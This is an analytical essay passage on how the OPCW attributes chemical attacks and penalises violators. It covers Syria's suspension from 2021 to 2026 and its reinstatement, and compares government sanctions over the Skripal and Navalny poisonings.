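The June vote probably made agreement harder, as Meier had predicted in August. But he also expected the meeting to be controversial without the vote, and the split was older. Trapp dates the Council's loss of unity to the Mechanism's first findings against the Syrian armed forces. In November 2017 the Council had two incompatible drafts, one sponsored by Iran and Russia that questioned the investigation of Khan Shaykhun, and another by Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States that blamed Syria and listed steps it had to take. The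 Council could not agree on any action.

Sanders-Zakre reports that at the Review Conference Syria opposed any reference to the Mechanism's findings, although Russia had voted to create that body. Attribution through the Security Council, the route Russia considers legitimate, had therefore proved just as divisive once it produced findings against Syria.

The organisation was also still able to act despite the division. In November 2019 the Conference amended the treaty's list of controlled chemicals for the first time, adding the novichok family of nerve agents, which includes the poison used in Salisbury.

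### Who pays for and steers the investigators

Opponents also doubt that the team can be fair. At a 2021 Security Council meeting, the Russian delegate accused the Secretariat of tailoring its inspections under Western pressure, according to the United Nations' summary, *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility*. He warned that any other state could end up in Syria's position.

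The funding gave this charge some basis. The 2019 budget for attribution relied on about €1.3 million in voluntary contributions on top of members' regular dues. In November 2018 Britain pledged £1 million for the investigations, Sweden 2 million kronor and Denmark €80,000. Britain's pledge alone would have covered most of the voluntary share, and Britain had drafted the decision and publicly blamed Syria. The pledges don't prove the money influenced any finding, but a court would not let one party to a case pay for the investigation. Funding the team entirely from compulsory dues would have solved the problem, but several opponents were trying to cut the attribution money from the regular budget.

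Governments have put pressure on the Secretariat before. Meier writes that in 2002 the United States forced out the first Director-General, José Bustani, because it feared that the work of OPCW inspectors would undermine its case for war in Iraq. In 2017 Edmond Mulet, who led the Joint Investigative Mechanism, complained of massive political pressure on his inspectors. India's fear that governments might exploit the Director-General's office was therefore reasonable, though Bustani's removal shows that the danger existed long before the OPCW could name violators.

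Some people who did not oppose attribution shared the concern. Angela Kane, a former head of the UN's disarmament office, said after the vote that a technical secretariat was now moving into "a very political sphere" (interview excerpted by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna). Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, called the creation of the team a step in the right direction that also had a downside.

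The reply has to rest on how the team has worked. The team has named Islamic State as well as the Syrian government, and it tested explanations that would have cleared the government. States outside the Western group were divided. At the 2021 meeting, India said that the team's second report, on the chlorine attack at Saraqib, fell short of its expectations of an impartial and objective investigation. Niger regretted that the team had not had access to the site. Mexico expressed confidence in the team's impartiality but opposed measures that would exclude any state.

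### The dispute over Douma

The most damaging accusations of bias concern the attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The Fact-Finding Mission reported in July 2018 that it had found signs of possible chlorine use and no evidence of sarin. In March 2019 it concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Syria and Russia disputed many technical and procedural details of the mission's work. Trapp thinks such missions are exposed to these accusations because the member states never negotiated the missions' standards of proof.

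Two former inspectors then challenged the investigation. An engineering assessment by one of them, Ian Henderson, leaked in May 2019. He had concluded that the two gas cylinders were more likely placed at the scene by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have pointed to a staged attack. The other inspector had complained in 2018 that a draft report overstated the chemical evidence for chlorine.

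The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks and published the result in February 2020. The investigators found that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality, that Henderson had played only a supporting role, and that much of the Mission's investigation had taken place without either man. Director-General Fernando Arias stood by the Mission's conclusions. But the inquiry did not examine the engineering or the chemistry, so it could not show that the dissenters were wrong. In 2021 Russia was still accusing the Mission of "outright fudging" and of intimidating free thinkers.

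The Investigation and Identification Team addressed the technical questions in its third report, in January 2023, and concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One hit the roof of an apartment building without passing fully through, then ruptured and released chlorine at very high concentrations into the floors below, which would explain how so many people had died so quickly. The team also investigated claims that the scene had been staged, including the Syrian government's, and found no concrete information to support them.

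This answered the dissenters far better than the leak inquiry had, because it dealt with the cylinders and the deaths instead of the two men's conduct. But it came almost five years after the attack, from another team within the same Secretariat, so a government that already distrusted the OPCW had little reason to change its mind. An outside review of the engineering and chemistry in 2019 would have been harder to dismiss.

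## The case for penalties by the organisation, and Syria's suspension from 2021 to 2026

Once the OPCW has named a violator, its members must decide whether to act. France led the states that wanted to penalise Syria. Shortly before the Conference met in April 2021, the French foreign ministry urged every member to support a draft decision and to reaffirm that repeated violations "cannot go unpunished".

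Naming perpetrators can deter attacks only if an official finding has consequences. If the OPCW concludes that a government dropped sarin on a town and the other members carry on as before, any government considering a chemical attack can assume that such a finding would do it no harm. This might even be worse than no finding, since the members can no longer cite uncertainty as their reason for doing nothing.

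The sponsors also had good reason to act through the OPCW, where Russia and China had no veto. FDD (2020), which wanted the United States to help France get Syria suspended, saw another advantage in the open ballot, since no state could side with Russia and later deny it.

Suspension also prevents a member that has used nerve gas from voting on the inspectors' budget or standing for election to the Council, which considers whether members are complying. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that Joanna Roper, the British ambassador to the OPCW, called suspension "a measured response" that would uphold the treaty and the integrity of the organisation.

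### The request of July 2020

Under Article XII, the Council must ask a member to put things right before the member can be suspended. The sponsors therefore began by drafting that request, three months after the attribution report of 8 April 2020 had blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. France (2020) described the draft as a chance for Syria to redress the situation, and added that the Conference would be "the next step".

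On 9 July 2020 the Council adopted the request by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to The Trench. It needed 28 votes to pass. If two of the 29 had abstained, the request would have failed, and the Conference could not have based a suspension on a missed deadline. Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, called the decision the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the treaty came into force.

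The Council gave Syria 90 days to complete three tasks:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, including sarin, the ingredients of sarin and any chlorine intended for prohibited purposes, along with its production facilities;
- resolve every outstanding issue in the declaration of its weapons that it had made on joining the treaty, of which there were 19 at the time.

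Besides the three attacks, the Council was concerned that Syria might still have a chemical weapons programme. Syria was supposed to have declared and given up its entire stockpile after joining the treaty in 2013. If its air force dropped sarin in 2017, the government must have kept part of its programme or started a new one. The Council also told the Secretariat to inspect the airbases involved twice a year, with full access to buildings and staff.

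President Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons, so telling inspectors where it had made the sarin for Ltamenah, as the Council asked, would have amounted to a confession. Few of the sponsors can have expected it to comply, but the request put Syria's choice on record and gave the Conference a clear way to judge whether it had cooperated.

Director-General Fernando Arias wrote to Faisal Mekdad, Syria's deputy foreign minister, on 20 July to set out these obligations and offer the Secretariat's help. Arias had received no reply by 14 October, a week after the deadline, and reported that day that Syria had completed none of the tasks, as the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) records.

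At this point the Council would normally have had to vote again to recommend a penalty to the Conference. But its July 2020 decision had already committed it to recommending "appropriate action" under Article XII if the Director-General reported that Syria had failed to comply. The sponsors therefore had to find 28 votes only once. They had a single vote to spare in July and might not have managed it a second time, especially if Syria's allies had spent the autumn lobbying the Council's members.

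### The vote of April 2021

France submitted its draft to the Conference in November 2020, and the members voted on it when the session resumed in April 2021. Nine days before the vote, the Investigation and Identification Team published its second report, on the attack at Saraqib. Negotiations failed to produce a text that everyone could accept.

On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. France had proposed the draft on behalf of 46 states, and it needed 68 votes to pass. As in 2018, it would have failed if abstentions had counted towards the total.

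Syria was allowed to vote on its own suspension and was one of the 15 states against, along with Russia, China and Iran. Its vote did not change the result, because the margin was 19 votes.

Support had grown since 2018, when the Conference first gave the OPCW the power to name perpetrators, even though suspending a member is a more hostile act than setting up an investigation. The Trench's *OPCW Syria webinar remarks* (2021) compared how each state voted on the two occasions. Eleven states that it counted as abstaining in 2018 voted for the suspension, while six moved the other way. Two that had opposed attribution now supported suspension, and no state that had supported attribution voted against it. The team's findings probably persuaded some governments that had been reluctant to take sides in 2018.

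The Syrian foreign ministry replied that only 45 per cent of the 193 members had voted for an "illegitimate decision", according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?*. The percentage is right, but only 8 per cent had voted against, and 57 members had neither voted nor abstained. Syria's delegate, Rania Alrifaiy, had urged members to reject "fabricated allegations" and to keep the OPCW from becoming a political tool. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused Western governments of pursuing regime change.

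China objected mainly to the procedure. It complained that members had not discussed the investigators' report enough and that forcing a vote would deepen confrontation, according to CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021). But members had received the first report more than a year earlier, and Syria had not answered the Director-General's letter. More discussion was unlikely to help unless Syria took part.

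In the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either organ or in any subsidiary body. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria kept its membership and obligations and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

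The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah. It had never suspended a member's rights before. Identifying the attacker took three of those four years.

### Whether losing a vote is a cost

Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* described the consequences as "first and foremost, symbolic". The case for this view is strong. Syria lost one vote out of 193, and that vote had not stopped the Conference from authorising attribution or suspending Syria. The suspension did not affect Syria's trade, its money or its officials' travel. A government fighting a civil war was also unlikely to care much about losing the right to chair an OPCW committee.

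The sponsors valued the message and made no great claims for the practical effect. The Independent's *France urges rebuke for Syria over chemical weapons use* (2021) described their proposal as a diplomatic rebuke. The European Union welcomed the decision as a "strong message" against impunity, according to EU Neighbours South's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021), and the French ambassador, Luis Vassy, called it "a good day for multilateralism". Syria Direct also saw some value in the symbolism, because the vote showed how many governments opposed Syria's conduct after a decade in which Russia and China had blocked action at the UN.

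The sponsors' reply is fair, but a rebuke penalises a state only if the state minds it. Syria's foreign ministry condemned the decision in the strongest terms, but ministries tend to do that whether or not a decision hurts. The government that replaced Assad's later provided better evidence. It was seeking acceptance abroad and worked hard to get the rights back, so they evidently mattered to it. The penalty is therefore likely to weigh most on states that care about their reputation, and such states are probably less inclined to use chemical weapons in the first place.

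Suspension is also limited because it can't easily be made harsher. Once the Conference had taken away Syria's vote and its right to hold office, it had little left to withhold that would have hurt Syria without also hampering inspections. The Director-General kept reporting that Syria had completed none of the three tasks, and on 30 November 2023, six days after the latest such report, the Conference tried a stronger measure.

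### The 2023 recommendation on chemical transfers

On 30 November 2023 the Conference decided that Syria had caused "serious damage" to the object and purpose of the Convention by possessing and using chemical weapons, submitting an inaccurate declaration and failing to destroy what it had hidden. This allowed the Conference to recommend collective measures under Article XII, which it had never done before, according to OPCW (2023). Forty-eight countries had proposed the decision.

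The Conference recommended that members prevent anyone from supplying Syria with certain chemical ingredients, manufacturing equipment and technology. The items came from a 2006 UN list and included dual-use equipment, which can make either ordinary products or weapons. The recommendation covered sales by a member's nationals, shipments through its territory and cargoes on its ships or aircraft. The Conference also asked members to help with criminal investigations of the attacks, and told the Director-General to report every year on transfers to Syria of chemicals listed in the Convention's annex.

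These measures came closer to a material penalty than the suspension had. A government that can't buy chemical reactors and ingredients will find it harder to make nerve agents, and its civilian chemical industry may suffer too. But the measures were only recommendations. The 48 states that sponsored them were the most likely to comply, and probably few of them had been selling Syria such equipment anyway.

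The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to ClickOrlando's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote* (2023). The measure received 18 fewer votes in favour than the suspension had, and 11 more states abstained. Some members may have been less willing to restrict their own trade than to take away another state's vote, although five fewer states voted against. A Syrian buyer could still look for suppliers in the 55 countries that had opposed the measure or abstained. The Director-General's annual report would make such sales riskier, but he could report only the transfers he knew about. Syria's foreign ministry rejected the decision and attributed it to "Western hatred towards developing countries", according to AFP's *Damascus 'rejects' watchdog vote curbing chemical exports to Syria* (2023).

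One provision of the OPCW decision applies beyond Syria. If the organisation finds any other member state responsible for a chemical attack in future, the Director-General must report on transfers of listed chemicals to that state. This is a mild consequence, but it is one of the few that follow without a proposal or vote once the OPCW has named a state.

The Conference also referred the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council and urged them to act. By the end of 2023 the OPCW had therefore used all four Article XII measures against Syria.

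### How Syria regained its rights

In 2021 the Conference decided that it would reinstate Syria's rights only after the Director-General had reported that Syria had completed all three of the tasks from July 2020. After the 2023 vote on transfers, France was still telling the Security Council that Syria had to meet its obligations to regain its rights, according to the United Nations.

Assad fled in December 2024, but the suspension applied to Syria as a state, so it stayed in force under the new government. The Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including that of the Investigation and Identification Team. Inspectors began visiting declared and suspected sites in March. They interviewed former experts and obtained documents that the old government had withheld for more than a decade.

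Full completion was still a long way off. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had reason to believe that there were about 100 more, according to AP (2026). In October 2025 the Council noted that the new authorities had incomplete documents and too little expertise and equipment, and that air strikes had hit suspected sites. Under the condition set in 2021, Syria might have had to wait years to regain its vote because its previous rulers had hidden their weapons so well.

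The members got round this in two steps. On 8 October 2025 the Council adopted a decision proposed by Qatar, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2025), on destroying remnants of the weapons where inspectors found them. In it, the Council encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension if Syria made "continued and sustained progress". The Council also renamed its standing agenda item to refer to the remnants of the "Assad-Era" programme.

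The Conference took the second step on 28 November 2025. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), it delegated the decision on Syria's rights to the Council, "taking into account any progress made". The Council could now restore the rights without the Conference, and Syria no longer had to complete every task first.

It also saved time, since Syria would otherwise have had to wait until the Conference met in late 2026 or ask for a special session. Syria's ambassador, Mohammad Katoub, had been pressing for its rights to be restored before the next annual session, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*.

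The draft decision had 44 sponsors, including France, Britain, the United States and Syria, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Only Brazil did not endorse it. Brazil proposed amendments, withdrew them, and then dissociated itself from the consensus, which let the decision pass. The Conference also noted the Director-General's understanding that the Council would base its decision on what the Secretariat told it about progress in destruction, so the Secretariat no longer had to certify that Syria had finished.

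Syria had made visible progress by the following summer. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule. On 15 June Syria amended its original declaration to add facilities, munitions, materials and storage sites. But according to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about the declaration were still unresolved on 29 June. In 2020 the Council had also been waiting for Syria to settle 19 issues, though not necessarily the same ones.

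On 9 July 2026, six years to the day after its original request, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar submitted the draft, and 66 other states co-sponsored it. Eyon (2026) reports in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* that Syria's state news agency called this the largest number of co-sponsors in the OPCW's history. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. On the same day, the Council approved a plan to verify the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and arrangements for inspecting storage sites there and at Homs.

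The suspension lasted a little over five years, and for the last 19 months it penalised a government that had not carried out the attacks. Katoub told the news agency that the victims were regaining the rights of their state, which it had lost because Assad's government had used chemical weapons against them. Syria's case points to a general weakness of penalties on states, which is that the people who ordered a violation may be out of power by the time the penalty ends, while their successors still have to earn its removal.

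Even after the decision, Syria must still complete the outstanding tasks, and the Council said it would keep monitoring progress, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Investigators can still pursue the individuals who planned or ordered attacks. Neither of the two 2025 decisions withdrew the recommendation on chemical transfers.

Restoring the rights early had a sound legal basis, because the Conference had set the condition itself and could change it. The condition was also arguably stricter than the Convention's, which is that a suspension lasts until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to meet its obligations. A government that has opened its sites and begun declaring hidden weapons could meet that test before it has finished the work. Insisting on completion would also have given the new authorities less reason to report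 further discoveries, since each one could have delayed the return of their vote.

The drawback is that a future violator now has reason to expect the OPCW to relax its conditions. The members tried to prevent this by stating in both 2025 decisions that they were responding to Syria's specific circumstances and setting no precedent. A suspended government could still cite the case, but it would struggle to claim the same treatment unless it had also opened its weapons sites to inspectors. Syria did so only after Assad lost power.

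## The case that costs come from governments, and the Skripal and Navalny poisonings

On its own authority, the OPCW could do no more to Syria than take away its rights to vote and hold office. Governments can impose harsher penalties without first getting 28 votes in the Council. They can expel a country's diplomats and spies, freeze its officials' money, refuse them visas and stop selling it technology. Some people therefore argue that a treaty body should supply facts that other countries will believe and leave penalties to governments.

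Under this division of labour, a government can act within days, whereas the OPCW took four years to suspend Syria. A government can also penalise the individuals it holds responsible instead of a whole state. An organisation that only reports on chemistry gives the accused less reason to deny it access. The United States already reviews other members' compliance independently, using its own intelligence, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). It certified in April 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty, without waiting for an OPCW vote.

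Governments can also coordinate outside the OPCW. In January 2018 France launched the Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons, whose members promise to increase pressure on those responsible for attacks. It had 38 members by the end of that year.

Three poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia test the argument. The OPCW has not named a culprit for any of them. The penalties Russia has faced came from governments, apart from its defeats in elections to the Council.

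### Salisbury, March 2018

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, later told the House of Commons that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had put a novichok nerve agent on Skripal's door handle. The Skripals survived after weeks in a critical condition, and the poison also harmed a detective, Nick Bailey. According to Parallel Parliament's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry Debate* (2025), the attackers threw away a perfume bottle containing the rest of the novichok. Charlie Rowley gave the bottle to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, on 30 June. She sprayed her wrists with it and died on 8 July.

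Britain deliberately responded fast. Jonathan Allen, a Foreign Office official, recalled that Russia had stalled Britain with statements and offers of help after Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian agent, died of radioactive poisoning in London in 2006. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Putin would have authorised Novichok poisonings, senior officials says*, Allen said that this time the government gave Russia just a day before taking the initiative. On 14 March Britain expelled 23 Russians whom it described as undeclared intelligence officers.

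Most of the other expulsions followed on 26 March. The United States expelled 60 Russians and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle, Ukraine expelled 13, and Canada, Germany, France and Poland expelled four each, according to CTV News. NATO cut the maximum size of Russia's mission from 30 people to 20, according to Euronews' *NATO chief says Russia underestimates unity of alliance over nerve agent attack* (2018).

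Sources usually count 153 expulsions but differ on the number of countries. Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) gives 28, while ITV News' *Vladimir Putin would have ordered Salisbury Novichok poisoning, inquiry told* (2024) gives 29. On CTV News's list, the United States and Britain made more than half of the expulsions. More than 160 of the OPCW's members expelled nobody.

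The OPCW was still collecting evidence at this point. Britain had asked it only to identify the chemical, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The OPCW makes this kind of technical assistance visit at a member's request, and the visit does not cover who used the weapon. The inspectors worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March, after an advance visit on the 19th. They took blood from the three victims, sampled places that might still be contaminated, and collected portions of the British samples to check the British analysis.

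On 12 April the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity. The public version left out the chemical's name, which members could read in a classified report, and included nothing about who had used it.

Most of the expulsions therefore came more than two weeks before the OPCW published its result. The governments relied on Britain's evidence and their own intelligence. Salisbury shows that governments can penalise a violator quickly, but it isn't evidence that they needed a treaty body's findings to do so.

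The OPCW's result was more useful afterwards. On 18 April Britain told the Council that all four laboratories had detected the nerve agent and that its purity suggested "a highly sophisticated laboratory", according to the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting*. Britain inferred the laboratory's sophistication from the purity the OPCW had established. A government that distrusted British scientists now had independent confirmation of the poison, but it could still question Britain's explanation of where it came from.

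After Sturgess died, the inspectors returned to test the bottle. The OPCW's second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published in September, confirmed that the bottle held the same chemical used in Salisbury, at a concentration of 97 to 98 per cent. The inspectors could not tell whether both came from the same batch, because they didn't know how the bottle had been stored and moisture had affected the earlier samples.

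By then the Conference had allowed members to ask for help identifying perpetrators, but this summary also covered only the chemical. British police and prosecutors built the case against individuals and have charged three suspected GRU officers, whom Russia refuses to extradite.

### What the expulsions cost Russia

Allen said the expulsions would have "severely dismantled" Russia's intelligence network, and the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, said Russian intelligence would need many years to recover, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both men represented the British government, which had led the response, so they had reason to overstate its effect. But the claim is plausible, because an embassy post gives an intelligence officer immunity from prosecution and a reason to be in the country.

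Russia later seems to have found other ways to operate. In December 2025 Jarvis cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that Russian state actors were recruiting proxies on social media and paying them in cryptocurrency. The 2018 expulsions may have contributed to this, but European governments also expelled many more Russian officials after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

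Russia denied involvement in the attack. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, attributed the expulsions to "colossal blackmail" by Washington, according to DW's *NATO cuts Russia mission amidst spy poisoning row*. Russia expelled 23 British diplomats in return, ABC13 reported, and later retaliated against the other governments. A government that penalises a violator on its own account has to expect retaliation, which may help explain why several large countries expelled only four people each.

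### Sanctions, a longer list of chemicals and a public inquiry

Further penalties for Salisbury came more slowly. A 1991 US law calls for sanctions once the government determines that a foreign state has used chemical weapons, and for harsher ones three months later unless that state gives assurances and allows inspections. The United States determined in August 2018 that Russia had used them, and restricted exports of goods important to national security. It imposed the second round in August 2019, about nine months late. That round barred US banks from buying new Russian government bonds, or lending to the Russian government, in currencies other than the rouble.

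In October 2018 the European Union created sanctions specifically for chemical weapons, which let it freeze the assets of people involved in an attack anywhere in the world and bar them from entering the EU. In January 2019 it applied them to four GRU officers over the Salisbury poisoning. Every EU member must agree to such decisions, so a penalty from governments can also depend on a vote, and any one member can block it.

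In November 2019 the OPCW decided to add novichok agents to the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. The U.S. State Department thought it highly likely that the Soviet Union had developed the agents to evade Western detection and international controls. Using them to poison people was already illegal, because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The listing added duties to declare the agents and admit inspectors. It was not a penalty on Russia, because these duties apply to every member and Russia joined the consensus for the change.

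The listing dealt with only part of the problem, because inspectors mostly check what a state has declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes in September 2017, less than six months before the attack in Salisbury. The United States concluded from the attack that Russia had kept an undeclared chemical weapons programme.

The most detailed public finding on responsibility came from a British inquiry into Sturgess's death, led by Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge. In December 2025, seven years and nine months after the attack on Skripal, he concluded that it "must have been authorised at the highest level, by President Putin" (Cooke, *Vladimir Putin ordered Skripal novichok poisonings in show of ‘Russian power’*). Such an inquiry can examine who gave the orders but cannot convict anyone.

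Britain sanctioned the entire GRU and 11 individuals on the same day, according to the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*. None of the 11 was among the three men charged over the poisoning. Eight were cyber officers, and the other three were GRU officers whom Britain accused of hostile activity in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Gulf Daily News reported that the Russian embassy called the accusations baseless and accused Britain of trying to disrupt peace talks over Ukraine.

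### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny, August 2020

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill on a flight in Siberia. His family and allies fought to have him flown to Germany, where doctors treated him and scientists could test his blood. A German military laboratory identified a novichok agent, and laboratories in France and Sweden reached the same conclusion.

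Germany asked the OPCW for help, and OPCW inspectors took their own samples from Navalny in Berlin. On 6 October the OPCW reported that the samples contained a nerve agent similar in structure to the novichoks on its newly extended list. This chemical was not on the list, so a state that possessed it had no specific duty to declare it as a listed agent, but using it as a weapon was still illegal.

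The next day France and Germany said they saw no credible explanation other than Russian involvement and responsibility. On 15 October the EU imposed asset freezes and travel bans on six Russian officials, including the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It also froze the assets of a state research institute for organic chemistry. Britain applied the same measures. The United States followed in March 2021.

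Of the three cases, this one best fits the proposed division of labour. The OPCW independently confirmed the type of poison, and nine days later governments penalised the people they held responsible. But the penalty was modest: governments expelled far fewer Russian intelligence officers and diplomats than in 2018, and the sanctions on six officials did not affect most of Russia's trade.

Russia denied involvement and complained that Germany had not given it enough evidence to open a criminal investigation. In October 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX of the Convention, which allows a member to ask another directly about a suspected violation and requires a reply within ten days. They chose a milder procedure than requesting clarification through the Council or a challenge inspection. Russia replied in time and sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany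 and Sweden, but its explanation did not satisfy the 45.

In November 2021 Director-General Fernando Arias told members that Navalny's poisoning remained a serious threat to efforts to eliminate chemical weapons. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas reported that Russia was accused of not answering Western countries' questions. The Russian ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, called the accusations over Navalny completely unfounded. Article IX of the Convention required Russia to reply, but the Convention set no automatic penalty for an unhelpful answer.

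### Navalny's death, February 2024

Five months after his poisoning, Navalny returned to Russia, where the authorities immediately arrested him. He died on 16 February 2024 in an Arctic penal colony. According to WSKG's *5 European nations say Alexei Navalny was poisoned and blame the Kremlin* (2026), Russian authorities said he had become ill after a walk and died of natural causes. This time foreign doctors could not examine him while he was alive, and Russia controlled the prison where he died.

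Two days before the second anniversary of Navalny's death, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands accused Russia of breaking the Convention. In the UK Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), they said they were "confident" that Navalny had been poisoned with a lethal toxin. They said tests on samples from him had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. They considered poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death, given epibatidine's toxicity and his reported symptoms.

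The evidence on who had done it was more circumstantial. The governments said that nobody except Russia had the ability to carry out the Salisbury attack and the 2020 poisoning, a reason to do so and so little respect for international law. They used weaker language about Navalny's death, noting that he had died in prison, which gave Russia the means, motive and opportunity to poison him. They nevertheless wrote to the Director-General to inform him of a Russian breach.

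They reported their own conclusion to the OPCW, whereas in 2018 and 2020 the organisation had taken its own samples to check the findings of Britain and Germany. Their statement did not identify the laboratories or explain how the samples reached them. There may be good reasons to protect whoever got the samples out of Russia, but other countries had to take more on trust than in the earlier cases.

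The OPCW also had little chance to investigate who was responsible, since Russia itself would have had to request its help.

### Whether the Convention covers toxins

Russia sent the Secretariat a note rejecting the accusation. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that the Convention does not govern toxins such as epibatidine. He said they fall under the biological weapons treaty, so the OPCW cannot discuss them, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. He added that Russia was ready for a fact-based expert discussion.

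The treaty's text contradicts him. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals as those that can cause death or other harm through their chemical action on life processes, "regardless of their origin". A frog's poison can therefore qualify, whether it is made by the frog or in a laboratory. The Convention's lists include two natural toxins, ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which can accumulate in shellfish. Epibatidine is not listed, but the ban also covers unlisted toxic chemicals, including the nerve agent used on Navalny in 2020.

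Tarabrin was right that the biological weapons treaty also covers toxins. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Putin of using "biological weapons", and the five governments alleged violations of both treaties. The two bans overlap, so a toxin can fall under both.

Russia would benefit if only the biological weapons treaty applied. That treaty has no inspectorate like the OPCW's, and it directs formal complaints to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A dispute about which treaty covers a frog toxin could therefore determine whether any independent organisation examines the case.

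Further sanctions followed within five months. The EU sanctioned six Russians over Navalny's poisoning and death (Radio Svoboda, *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян через причетність до отруєння*). On 6 July 2026 Britain sanctioned two Russian research institutes and senior staff, accusing them of helping to develop novichok and epibatidine (The Jerusalem Post, *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*).

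### The three cases compared

| | Salisbury, 2018 | Navalny, 2020 | Navalny's death, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW's contribution | Confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent | Confirmed a nerve agent related to the listed novichoks | Received the governments' report; had not confirmed the toxin when they accused Russia |
| Who blamed Russia | Britain and its allies; later a British inquiry | France, Germany and their allies | Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden |
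| First penalty | 10 days after the attack | 8 weeks after the attack | More than 2 years after the death |
| Main costs | 153 expulsions; US limits on exports and lending; EU sanctions on four GRU officers; later British sanctions on the whole GRU | EU and British sanctions on six officials and one institute; US sanctions | EU sanctions on six people; British sanctions on two institutes and senior staff |
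| Russia's response | Denial and retaliatory expulsions | Denial and counter-questions | Denial and the claim that the Convention does not cover toxins |

The speed of the response depended heavily on who held the evidence. Britain controlled the scene in Salisbury, and Germany had access to Navalny in 2020. When Navalny died in 2024, Russia controlled both the prison and his body. Governments can act without an OPCW vote, but they still need persuasive evidence.

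The penalties also became lighter after Salisbury. One likely reason is that the 2018 attack there endangered the British public and killed a British woman, whereas Navalny was a Russian citizen and both attacks on him took place in Russia. The Convention, however, bans a government from using chemical weapons against its own citizens just as it bans their use abroad.

### Whether the penalties deterred Russia

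The obvious objection is that the response to Salisbury did not prevent the poisoning of Navalny. Less than two and a half years after the 153 expulsions, someone poisoned him with a nerve agent from the same family. If the five governments are right, Russia used another poison in 2024, after more sanctions. Britain also accuses Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

The inquiry into Sturgess's death suggests one reason why blame alone might not deter. Hughes concluded that the attack on Skripal was most likely a public demonstration of Russian state power, and that the Kremlin would have accepted being blamed for it. If so, being blamed may have served the attackers' purpose, and only the penalties that followed could have made them regret the attack.

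But nobody knows how many attacks Russia would have carried out without the penalties. Allen thought the speed and scale of the response in 2018 would have "quite shocked" Russia, ITV News reported. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, believed Russia had underestimated the allies' unity. A penalty that Russia did not expect could hardly have deterred the Salisbury attack, but it could have made Russia more cautious afterwards.

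The later attacks are at least consistent with this. Both took place inside Russia, where the attackers did not need to cross a Western border and foreign police could not investigate. In 2024 the Russian authorities attributed the death to natural causes, and identifying the toxin took a long time, which looks more like concealment than a demonstration of power.

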